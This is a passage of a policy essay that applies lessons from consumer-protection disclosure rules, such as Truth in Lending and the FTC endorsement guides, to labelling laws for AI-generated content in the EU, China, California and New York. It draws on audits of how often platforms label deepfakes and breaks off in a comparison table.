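# Can the lessons of consumer-protection disclosure make labels on AI-generated content work?

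## What a disclosure rule is and what it means for one to work

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires one party to tell another something, rather than controlling what anyone may sell or say. A lender must state the cost of a loan before the borrower signs. A surgeon must describe an operation and its alternatives before the patient agrees to it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, call the party who must give the information the "discloser" and the party who receives it the "disclosee". The discloser usually handles such dealings every day, while the disclosee may face the choice only once.

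Governments have recently begun applying the same technique to images, video, sound and text made with AI. California's AI Transparency Act and the European Union's AI Act, both from 2024, require notices on some of this material, as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Consumer law has required notices for more than half a century, and researchers have measured many of the results.

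A disclosure rule has to specify who must tell whom, what they must tell them, and when. These questions are easy to answer for a loan, where the lender tells the borrower the price before the contract becomes binding. All of them are harder for AI-generated content. One company makes the software, someone else uses it, and a third party, often a social media platform, shows the result. The audience is anyone who comes across it, perhaps months later and after the file has been shared several times.

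### Why legislators choose disclosure

A legislature that worries about expensive loans could cap the interest rate or ban the worst products. Disclosure is gentler because it doesn't regulate prices, quality or entry to the market. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider trace much of its appeal to the American convictions that markets should be free and that people should decide for themselves. Disclosure also costs the government almost nothing. The lender or seller pays, and is usually the one blamed for the scandal that prompted the law. They seldom resist hard because the alternative might be worse. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act by 92 votes to none.

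None of this is evidence that disclosure works. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude from a survey of the empirical literature that it "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". They also think belief in disclosure is close to unfalsifiable, because reformers respond to each failure by calling for a better form. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, adds that notices use up people's attention, which no budget records. He likens that attention to a common pasture on which every lawmaker grazes a few more animals. Each new notice looks trivial by itself, but an American home buyer receives at least fifty forms when closing a mortgage.

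Their critics accept much of this record but draw a different lesson. The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015) agrees that disclosure mostly fails, but blames a society that has not regulated the marketplace properly and lets firms use disclosure to take advantage of consumers. History partly supports that view. Fleming (2018), in *The Long History of "Truth in Lending"*, shows that rules on disclosing the cost of credit began before the First World War alongside price limits. A model law that reformers and small lenders drafted together capped what lenders could charge and required them to state the charge as a single monthly rate. The price limits eroded only in the late 1970s and 1980s, and consumer protection then relied on disclosure far more than the drafters of the 1968 Act had imagined. So a legislature can adopt both disclosure and a substantive rule,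 and a notice that fails alone might have worked well enough alongside such a rule.

### Three American regimes

Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 as Title I of the *Consumer Credit Protection Act*. It applies to creditors, roughly those who regularly lend to individuals for personal or household purposes and who either impose a finance charge (the cost of the credit in dollars) or take repayment in more than four instalments. Creditors must disclose, among other things, the finance charge, the total of payments and the annual percentage rate (APR), the standard yearly measure of what a loan costs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now administers the rules. Under its *General disclosure requirements*, creditors must give borrowers these figures in writing, before the deal is concluded and separate from other text. For most loans, the finance charge and the APR must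 stand out from the rest.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, regulates the wording of prospectuses, the documents in which companies and other issuers describe the securities they offer to the public. Since 1 October 1998, the SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) has required issuers to write the cover page, summary and risk factors section in short sentences and everyday words, in the active voice, without legal jargon or multiple negatives, and with tables or bullet lists for complex material where possible. The rest of the prospectus must meet a looser standard of being clear, concise and understandable.

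The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies the general statute against deception to people who praise a product. The guides are interpretations, not law, but an advertiser who ignores them risks enforcement under the statute. If an endorser has a connection to the advertiser that the audience would not expect, both must make sure the audience learns of it. Kirkland & Ellis' *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists payment, free products, family ties and early access among the examples of such connections. The notice must be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and online it must be unavoidable. An influencer who leaves the praise in plain view but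 puts the notice behind a link marked "more" has not complied.

Of the three, the endorsement notice is most like a label on AI-generated content. Both are a few words about where a message came from, attached to a post in a crowded feed. A loan disclosure, unlike an AI label, gives people a number they can compare with another.

### Labels for people and markings for machines

An AI label is a visible or audible notice that content was generated or altered by AI. A machine-readable marking is a signal inside the file that only software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. In public debate, people often conflate the two by calling both "watermarking".

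*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes one family of markings, which relies on digital signatures. The software that creates an image attaches a cryptographically secured record of the image's origin, and later tools can add to that record. People looking at the image don't see the record unless another program, usually the platform's, reads it and displays a notice. The record may not last until then, because ordinary image and video editors can alter or remove metadata, as *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) points out. A marked file may therefore have no label, and a creator can label an unmarked file by typing "made with AI" in the caption.

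### What a label is for

A label can serve at least three aims. It can disclose how content was made, protect people from deception, or help preserve trust in genuine material, so that a real photograph still counts as evidence.

The first two apply to different content more often than one might expect. In their 2023 brief, Wittenberg and colleagues sort content by whether AI made it and whether it misleads, and all four combinations occur. Digital art made from a text prompt is AI-generated and harmless. A video spliced by hand to put real footage out of context is misleading but involves no AI. A process label, which describes how content was made, therefore belongs only on the art, while a harm label, which warns that content may mislead, belongs only on the video.

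Even when AI-generated content is misleading, a label may do only half of what its sponsors hoped. In 2025 experiments on such images with 7,579 Americans, Wittenberg and colleagues found that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims but had little effect on people's stated willingness to engage with the post, for instance by sharing it. That result could satisfy a regulator who wanted only to inform viewers, but not one who wanted to slow the spread of fakes.

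Even an accurate label may reduce trust in genuine material. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that people may confuse the authenticity of a picture with the truth of the information it accompanies, and so believe true information less. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, opposes mandatory labels and recommends that policymakers instead build trust in digital content as a whole.

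An accurate label can still mislead people about where content came from. Helberger and colleagues report that viewers tend to take a generic "AI-generated" label to mean that AI made the whole thing, even when a person wrote the text and used AI for light editing. Consumer lending had a similar problem. Fleming describes the Morris Plan banks, which made small loans in the early twentieth century and quoted a rate of 6 per cent. On a $100 loan, the bank kept back $6 of interest and a $2 fee, so the borrower received $92 and repaid the loan monthly. The borrower had the use of about $46 on average over the year and paid $8 for it, a rate of more than 17 per cent. The quoted 6 per cent was accurate as a share of the original $100, but it hid what the loan actually cost.

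*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, mainly argues that disclosure rules have different aims and so need different tests of success. The aim of a single law can also change, as it did with the Truth in Lending Act. When Senator Paul Douglas introduced the bill in 1960, its stated purpose was to end deception about the cost of credit and to discourage excessive borrowing. By 1967 the purpose had become stronger competition among lenders. A borrower who reads the APR, switches to a cheaper lender and borrows just as much would count as a success under the 1967 purpose, but not under the original aim of discouraging excessive borrowing.

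### Five conditions

Once the aim is settled, an AI label works only if five things happen:

1. Somebody applies it to the content that ought to carry it. The share of such content that does carry a label is its coverage.
2. People notice it.
3. They understand it.
4. They use it, in whatever way the aim requires.
5. They do not misread its absence on other items.

Understanding here means what people can correctly state or work out when tested. Asking them whether they found a notice clear is a poor substitute for testing them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of college students who said they knew their rights under the warning that American police give to suspects. Nearly 96 per cent of them wrongly believed that any confession would cancel the right to a lawyer.

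Regulators' own tests cover only part of what a disclosure must do to work. Hogarth and Merry explain in *Designing Disclosures to Inform Consumer Financial Decisionmaking* that the Federal Reserve mainly tested whether consumers recognised and understood a disclosure's key features, and only to a limited extent whether they could use it to make a decision.

The first three conditions combine by simple multiplication:

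share informed = share labelled × share who notice × share who understand

In an invented case, platforms label 60 per cent of the AI-generated videos that should have a label, half the viewers of a labelled video notice the label, and half of those who notice it understand it. If all the videos draw equal audiences, viewers notice and understand a label in only 15 per cent of viewings (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15), even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

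Each share is a share of what remains after the step before, so the share informed can't exceed the smallest of the three. If platforms label one video in ten, a notice that every viewer sees and understands still informs only one viewing in ten, and better wording won't change that. Effort usually achieves the most at the weakest step. With coverage at 0.1 and the other two shares at 0.5, raising coverage by one percentage point raises the share informed by 0.25 points, while raising noticing by one point raises it by 0.05 points.

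The formula gives every video equal weight, so it can overstate how well a labelling scheme works. Many platforms have relied on creators to declare their own use of AI, and Wittenberg and colleagues observe in their 2023 brief that the people who do the most harm with these tools are unlikely to do so. Coverage could be 60 per cent overall but near zero among fraudulent videos. If the aim is to protect people from deception, the formula should use the coverage among fraudulent videos.

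The product leaves out use, partly because what counts as use depends on the disclosure's aim and partly because people can act on a label they have misunderstood. A viewer who thinks "AI-generated" means "false", for example, will believe the post less without having understood the label. Hogarth and Merry note that when some consumers shop around, lenders may cut prices to attract them, so a disclosure that few people read could still benefit many. Labels on fake videos seem to have no equivalent effect, because one viewer noticing the label does little for the next viewer who misses it.

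The absence of a label can also affect how viewers judge an item. Earlier research on fact-checking found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some posts made the posts without warnings seem more credible. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that AI labels could produce a similar "implied authenticity effect". In the invented case, 40 of every 100 viewings are of AI-generated videos without a label. If the missing label persuades viewers in 15 of those 40 that a video they would otherwise have doubted is genuine, the scheme misleads as many people as it informs. Wider coverage would leave fewer AI-generated videos unlabelled, but it would also give viewers better reason to trust any video without a label.

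## What AI-labelling laws require

Measuring coverage requires first deciding which content should carry a label, and legislators have made very different decisions. The European Union (EU) makes professional users of AI label content that could deceive. China makes almost everyone who produces or publishes synthetic material responsible for labelling it. California requires a hidden marking but lets users choose whether to add a visible label, while New York's rule covers only artificial performers in advertisements.

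### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and two of its duties concern content. A provider, the company that makes an AI system and markets it under its own name, must put a machine-readable marking in the images, video, audio and text the system produces. A deployer, the person or firm that uses the system professionally, must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and on some texts about matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider's marking doesn't count as the deployer's label.

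The EU delayed one part of this at the last moment. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. That period has now ended. Deployers got no extension, but neither duty is retroactive. A deepfake generated in July 2026 never needs a label. For text, the publication date counts, so an article generated in July and published in September does need one.

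The deployer's label must be "clear and distinguishable" and reach people by the time they are first exposed to the content. The European Commission applies that test to every viewer of a post, not just the first. A notice in the terms of use or under several layers of menus fails the test.

A provider or deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a studio with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

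### Which content counts as a deepfake

The AI Act defines a deepfake as a picture, video or sound, made or altered by AI, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear" authentic or truthful. Read literally, the word "existing" excludes a photorealistic portrait of a woman who doesn't exist, or footage of a riot that never took place. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal scholars have not reached a consensus on how broad the definition is.

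The Commission chose a broad reading in its July guidelines. Content qualifies if its subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't qualify, nor do mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement. The Commission reasoned that an invented but believable person can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real one.

Whether something "would falsely appear" authentic depends on the context and the audience, not on the deployer's intentions. A deployer who can foresee that children or elderly people will see a video has to consider whether it would fool them. Small edits usually fall outside the definition. The European Commission gives colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by from the background as examples, but it warns that heavier background editing of a news photograph may count. In advertising, a real car in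 front of an AI-generated landscape needs no label as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. An AI image needs a label if it makes the product look better than it is.

This gives the duty a sensible target but makes it harder to apply. A rule that covered all AI output would be simpler, since the deployer knows whether it used AI. Under the EU's rule, the deployer must also judge how the result will look to strangers, and the deployer has an interest in the answer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "existing" means. It could prefer the narrower reading.

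### Private individuals, art and reviewed text

The AI Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Its draft of May 2026 had not exempted deepfakes that people make publicly available. The final version leaves much of what circulates on social media outside the duty to label, however many people see it.

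The exemption does not cover professional activity, which includes any activity that someone regularly earns money from. An influencer with sponsors is therefore a deployer. The provider's duty applies to private use as well, so an image generator must still mark a file made as a joke between friends.

Art, satire and fiction get a lighter rule. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film studio that uses a deepfake of a dead actor could put the notice in the opening credits, and a gallery could print it on the ticket. The work must be evidently artistic or satirical to its audience, and the ordinary rule applies if it both informs and entertains. The lighter rule will rarely help advertisers. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out that the guidelines require standard labelling in every advertising example in this part.

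Text has the widest exception. The labelling duty covers only text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. It doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text, or an editor has controlled it, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The review must deal with substance and include fact-checking; correcting the spelling isn't enough. A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label, once an editor has properly checked it. The exception makes sense if the aim is to protect readers from unchecked claims, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whether AI wrote the article.

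### The code of practice and its icons

Article 50 doesn't specify what a label should look like. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, provides much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, found the code adequate in July. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must show that their own methods meet the law.

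The code generally requires providers to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark, which exempts most social media posts.

For deployers, the code describes a visible label in some detail:

- **Wording.** The main element is the capitalised acronym "AI". Adding "generated" or "modified" is optional.
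- **Size.** The code sets no minimum. The label must be readable and recognisable.
- **Position.** The label belongs on the content or in an overlay that appears to be on it, clear of other elements. The top right corner is the suggested example for images and video.
- **Timing.** On video, the label appears at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deepfake opens with a short spoken disclaimer.

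Deployers can meet the design rules with one of three free icons: a basic "AI", one for fully generated content and one for modified content. The European Commission had researchers test designs on people in several member states before it published them. According to the Commission, all the designs were highly noticeable, but those with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The code nevertheless requires only the acronym, so deployers can comply fully with the basic icon.

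PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports a possible reason, from the law firm Bird & Bird, for avoiding the word "generated". The word might suggest that a work has no human author and so weaken its copyright. If that was the reason, the drafters made the label somewhat less clear to viewers to protect publishers' copyright.

The tests are still more than most disclosure rules get before adoption. They covered perceived authenticity, noticeability, understandability and trust. But the code's account of the results relies partly on respondents saying that explicit wording reduced ambiguity, which is weaker evidence than a test of comprehension.

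In the EU, content counts as a deepfake only if it could mislead, yet according to the code's introduction, the label is meant to inform people only about AI's role, not about trustworthiness. Viewers may not distinguish a label about AI's role from a warning about deception.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require it to label what its users upload. An older EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public security and public health. Its Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive generated or manipulated images, audio and video among the measures a platform can take, together with an easy way for users to flag such content.

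Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act is an expectation more than a command, because a platform can choose another measure if it is reasonable, proportionate and effective. Rijsbosch and colleagues show how later documents have strengthened that expectation. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections, for example, recommend clear labels that stay in place when users reshare a post. The article also covers more content than the AI Act because it applies whatever tool someone used, so it includes fakes made by hand in an image editor. But the Digital Services Act doesn't prescribe a label's wording, size or position, and in practice the platforms' own labels appeared on only a third of the deepfakes that the experts in Rijsbosch and colleagues' study identified.

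### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They impose duties at every stage from generation to distribution. Companies that offer generation services must put visible labels on content that could confuse the public, such as realistic faces, voices and scenes, and must write hidden information into the metadata of all synthetic files.

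Platforms must then look for that information and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the user declares AI use, they tell viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If a platform finds neither but detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. People who post synthetic content must declare it, and unlike the EU's rules, the measures don't exempt private individuals. A user can ask a generation service for a file without the visible label, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

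A mandatory national standard specifies the label's form more strictly than the European code does. The label must combine a term for AI with a term for generation or synthesis. On an image, the height of the lettering must be at least 5 per cent of the shorter side. A video must show the label at the start for at least two seconds. The measures set no fines of their own, so regulators punish breaches under other laws.

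The Chinese system is unusual in having three grades of certainty. The grades accurately reflect what the platform knows, but viewers have to distinguish "is", "may be" and "suspected" while scrolling through a feed.

### California and New York

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 2 August. It covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, giving the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool that detects this disclosure, and a visible label that users can choose to add. The Act doesn't require either disclosure for text.

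California's lawmakers evidently expect the benefit to come later, through software. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data (records of where a file came from) and clearly show users when it indicates AI. They must not knowingly remove this data if they can technically avoid doing so. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must embed similar records in genuine recordings by default. That could eventually help with unlabelled content, since a real photograph would carry evidence of its own origin. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act, predicts in his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that most people "won't notice dramatic changes overnight". He has written another bill, SB 1000, to bring the act closer to international standards.

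The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for the largest AI companies and much less than the EU could fine them.

New York's law on synthetic performers covers only advertisements. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it took effect in June 2026. A synthetic performer is an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not an identifiable person. Anyone who produces an advertisement and actually knows that it contains one must disclose this conspicuously in the advertisement. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a real performer's speech, and advertisements for films, games and similar works that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

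### The laws side by side

| Law | Who must do what | Main exemptions | Penalty | Does it fix wording, size, position and timing? | Did anyone test the prescribed label on the public before adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers mark output; deployers label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Private individuals; human-reviewed text; lighter rule for art and satire | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The Act fixes timing only (by first exposure). The voluntary code adds wording, position and repetition, but no minimum size | Yes, for the optional icons |
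| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms reduce systemic risks; prominent marking is one listed measure | Smaller platforms | Up to 6% of turnover | No | No prescribed label |
| China's labelling measures | Generation services, platforms and users all label or declare | Visible label removable at the user's request, with conditions | Under other laws | Yes, through a mandatory standard | No published test known |
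| California AI Transparency Act | Large providers embed hidden disclosures and offer a visible one; platforms show provenance data from 2027 | Text; smaller providers | $5,000 per violation per day | No | No prescribed label |
| New York synthetic performer law | Advertisers disclose AI-made performers | Audio; translation; some advertisements for creative works | $1,000, then $5,000 | No | No prescribed label |

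New York and California leave the form of a visible notice almost entirely to the people who apply it, as the FTC does with endorsements. This flexibility suits laws meant for many media, but viewers may then see a dozen different labels for the same fact.

### One flood video under each law

Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon uses a popular AI tool in October 2026 to make a realistic video of a river flooding a city street. The hobbyist posts it on a large social media platform for fun and earns nothing from it. A home insurer then downloads the video and runs it unchanged in an online advertisement.

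On the Commission's reading, the video is a deepfake because the flood looks real and could plausibly have happened. The company behind the tool must mark the file, but a tool on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, so this clip may be unmarked. As a private individual, the hobbyist doesn't have to label the video. The platform isn't a deployer, but under the Digital Services Act it should consider marking the video prominently if false disaster footage poses a risk to public security.

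Under the European Commission's guidelines, the insurer probably doesn't have to label its advertisement, because people who receive or pass on AI content are not treated as deployers if they had no authority over the use of AI to make it. The Commission encourages professionals who spread such content to inform the audience, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to. A deepfake made by an exempt private person can therefore end up in a national advertising campaign without anyone having a duty under Article 50 to show a label. The insurer could still be liable under the law on misleading advertising if it presents the flood as real.

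The result reverses if the insurer uses AI to add a submerged house to the clip, because it then becomes a deployer and must label the advertisement. If it instead hires an agency that generates the flood from a prompt, the agency must label it, and the insurer need not because it only commissioned the work. Neither could rely on the lighter rule for creative works, since the video is meant to sell insurance.

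If the same events had happened in California, the tool's maker would have had to embed a hidden disclosure and offer the hobbyist a visible label, which the hobbyist could decline. The act would place no duty on the insurer. From January 2027 the platform would have to display the provenance data, provided that it survived the download and the second upload. In New York the insurer could show an empty flooded street without any notice, but if the advertisement included an AI-generated resident praising the company, the insurer would have to disclose that the resident was synthetic, provided that it knew. Under China's measures the video would normally have been labelled earliest, by the tool itself. The hobbyist would then have had to declare it as AI-generated on posting, and the insurer would have had to declare it again when uploading the advertisement.

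## Whether the label is applied at all

A labelling law can fail before anyone looks at a screen, because nobody may have applied the label. Coverage, the share of content that ought to carry a label and does, depends on who must disclose, what they lose by it, and how likely anyone is to catch them if they don't. Someone who cared only about money would disclose whenever

cost of disclosing < chance of getting caught × penalty

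If an advertiser in New York expects a notice about a synthetic performer to cost $100 in lost sales, and the penalty for a first violation is $1,000, disclosing pays only if the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent. If the chance were one in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000. Many people obey the law without making this calculation, and a well-known company also risks its reputation. But a penalty that looks severe may deter almost nobody if the authorities rarely find violations.

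### Truth in Lending with and without inspectors

Suppose a shop sells furniture for $1,000 and lets the buyer pay $100 a month for a year. The buyer pays $200 extra. The APR is about 35 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent that $200 on $1,000 suggests, because, as with the Morris Plan loans, the buyer pays off the debt over the year. In a 1983 national survey, more than 90 per cent of American households underestimated the rate in a question of this kind, some by much more than others.

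In *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*, the economists Stango and Zinman (2007) call this mistake payment/interest bias. It gives lenders a reason to advertise low monthly payments without the interest rate. The Truth in Lending Act forbids such ads, but some lenders ran them anyway. In a 1997 case, the FTC accused a car dealer of promoting the "luxury of low payments" without stating an APR. Stango and Zinman wanted to know whether the Act protected the borrowers who made the mistake, and whether that protection depended on enforcement.

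Every lender had to state the APR, but enforcement varied. Federal agencies regularly inspected banks. Finance companies, which lend money but aren't banks, had no such inspections, so lawsuits were a much more important threat to them. In April 1981, an overhaul of the Act reduced the penalties and made it much harder to sue. This weakened enforcement at finance companies but hardly changed it at banks.

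This gave Stango and Zinman three comparisons to combine: between more and less biased borrowers, between banks and finance companies, and between loans from before and after the overhaul. If the "gap" is the extra interest that more-biased borrowers pay, the calculation is roughly

effect of weaker enforcement = (change in the gap at finance companies) − (change in the gap at banks)

Subtracting the change at banks removes anything that affected biased borrowers everywhere, such as a general rise in interest rates. In their preferred version, Stango and Zinman also compared loans held by the same household, so lasting characteristics such as a poor credit record can't explain why a household paid more on one loan than on another.

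More-biased households paid interest rates about 3 to 4 percentage points higher when they borrowed from finance companies after the overhaul. They did not pay significantly more in any other case. On a typical car loan, this meant a more-biased household could borrow 6 to 8 per cent less for the same monthly payment.

The evidence on coverage is indirect, because Stango and Zinman observed the rates borrowers paid, not whether each lender had disclosed the APR. Few households held the mix of loans needed for the within-household comparison, though a broader comparison of all the loans gave similar results. The pattern is still hard to explain without enforcement, because customers of banks and finance companies had the same right to see the APR, but those who most needed it paid more only where enforcement was weak.

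Enforcement also costs money. The published version of *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2011) reports that the cost of complying with the Act appears to have raised interest rates overall. Strict enforcement narrowed the gap between confused and careful borrowers but may not have made the average loan cheaper.

### Influencers who don't mention the money

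People who promote products online resemble the makers of AI videos more than banks do. Many work alone, publish constantly and never meet an inspector. *Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, 2018) measured how often they disclose affiliate marketing, in which a creator posts a link to a shop and earns a commission when viewers buy through it. The links contain recognisable codes, so software can find paid content even if the creator doesn't disclose the payment.

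Mathur and colleagues collected about 516,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest pins in 2017 and found affiliate links in 3,472 of the videos and 18,237 of the pins. Only 10.49 per cent of those videos and 7.03 per cent of those pins disclosed the affiliate relationship. Most of the disclosures were phrases such as "affiliate link", which the FTC considers insufficient. Just 1.82 per cent of those videos and 2.43 per cent of those pins explained that the creator earned a commission. The researchers looked for disclosures only in English descriptions, so creators writing in other languages may behave differently.

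European authorities found a somewhat better record a few years later. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* describes a check of 576 influencers that the European Commission and authorities in 24 countries published in early 2024. Of these influencers, 97 per cent posted commercial content, but only 20 per cent systematically disclosed it as advertising. The share of advertisements that were labelled could have been well above 20 per cent, because an influencer who labelled nine out of ten would presumably not have counted as systematic. The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

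The lowest estimate of disclosure comes from Twitter. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) used software to identify sponsored posts among more than 100 million posts and concluded that 96 per cent of the sponsored posts were undisclosed. That figure depends on how well the software recognises hidden sponsorship, but even their most cautious method gave 82 per cent. The undisclosed share fell only slightly over time, despite stricter enforcement.

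Germany had more success. It applied its advertising rules to social media in 2016 and began fining influencers the next year, according to the Rotman School of Management. In *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, Ershov and Mitchell (2025) compared German influencers on Instagram with a control group of Spanish ones and found that many of the Germans started using the recommended disclosure terms. German courts also heard an unusually large number of cases about hidden advertising (*Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, 2024), whereas the detailed codes in many countries are not mandatory. Fines and lawsuits against individual influencers may explain why the German rules changed behaviour more than the stricter enforcement on Twitter did.

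### How many deepfakes carry a label

Researchers can't measure the coverage of AI labels as easily, because an AI-generated video has no equivalent of the affiliate link. Software can count the labels on a platform, but to count the missing ones, someone has to look at the unlabelled posts and judge which came from AI.

Rijsbosch and colleagues did this on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026 they set up new accounts and searched each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen were about subjects where a fake could harm the public, such as "war", "police", "migrants" and "explosion". The other five referred to AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After removing duplicates and unsuitable items, they had 10,722 posts.

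Labels have become common. In the full set, 34 per cent of posts on Instagram carried one, as did 21 per cent on TikTok, 12 per cent on YouTube and 5 per cent on X. These shares are higher than an ordinary user would see, because a quarter of the posts came from the AI keywords. Creators added roughly 40 per cent of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. X and YouTube don't disclose enough to calculate this share.

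To find the missing labels, three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They used the European Commission's broad definition of a deepfake and judged each post as an inexperienced viewer would, after one viewing at normal speed. They classed 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. Searches for keywords about public harm had produced 43 of the deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33 per cent) carried an AI label from the platform. Among the sampled deepfakes with visible view counts, the median had 160,000 views.

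AI-generated posts found through AI keywords were much more likely to have a label. A creator who writes "madewithai" in a caption is probably not trying to hide that the post is AI-generated, and the keyword may also help the platform detect it. Fake war footage was less likely to have a label than posts by people showing off their software, which is the wrong way round if the aim is to prevent deception.

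The 33 per cent figure is rough. If the 43 deepfakes were a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 48 per cent. Classifying the posts was also difficult. In the main round, two coders judged each post independently and agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether it was a deepfake. Their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion.

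The coders probably missed some of the best fakes, because they classed a post as generated only when they saw clear signs of it. Five posts in which they found no clear signs did carry an AI label. The audit would have counted a convincing fake video as genuine if no platform had recognised it. Including such videos would lower the measured coverage, though including convincing fakes that do have labels would raise it.

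Official data can't fill the gap either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to identify which decisions involved applying a label. Instagram was the only one of the four platforms with entries on synthetic media that they could usefully analyse, and 99.97 per cent of those entries concerned content that it had removed or made less visible. Platforms evidently deal with some fakes by means other than labels, and a sample of posts still online can't show how many.

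### What happens to a marked file

If a deepfake has no label, the AI tool may never have marked the file, the mark may have been lost on the way, or the platform may have failed to read it. Test uploads help to separate these causes because the researcher knows where each file came from. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They obtained 17 files and posted them unchanged, for a total of 59 uploads. A day later, 36 of the uploads (61 per cent) had an AI label.

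Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals that the researchers could detect with free tools, so missing signals explain only a few of the failures to label. All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube did not label the files from OpenAI, although those files contained signed metadata. Luma's two files had only a visible watermark, and the platforms labelled them in two of seven uploads.

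The researchers then downloaded their own posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools can read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. A video can therefore lose its label when someone saves it from one platform and posts it on another, even if no one intends to deceive. People can also remove marks deliberately. Such losses may partly explain why platforms labelled 61 per cent of fresh test files but only 33 per cent of the deepfakes already in circulation.

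In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items.

| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
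|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
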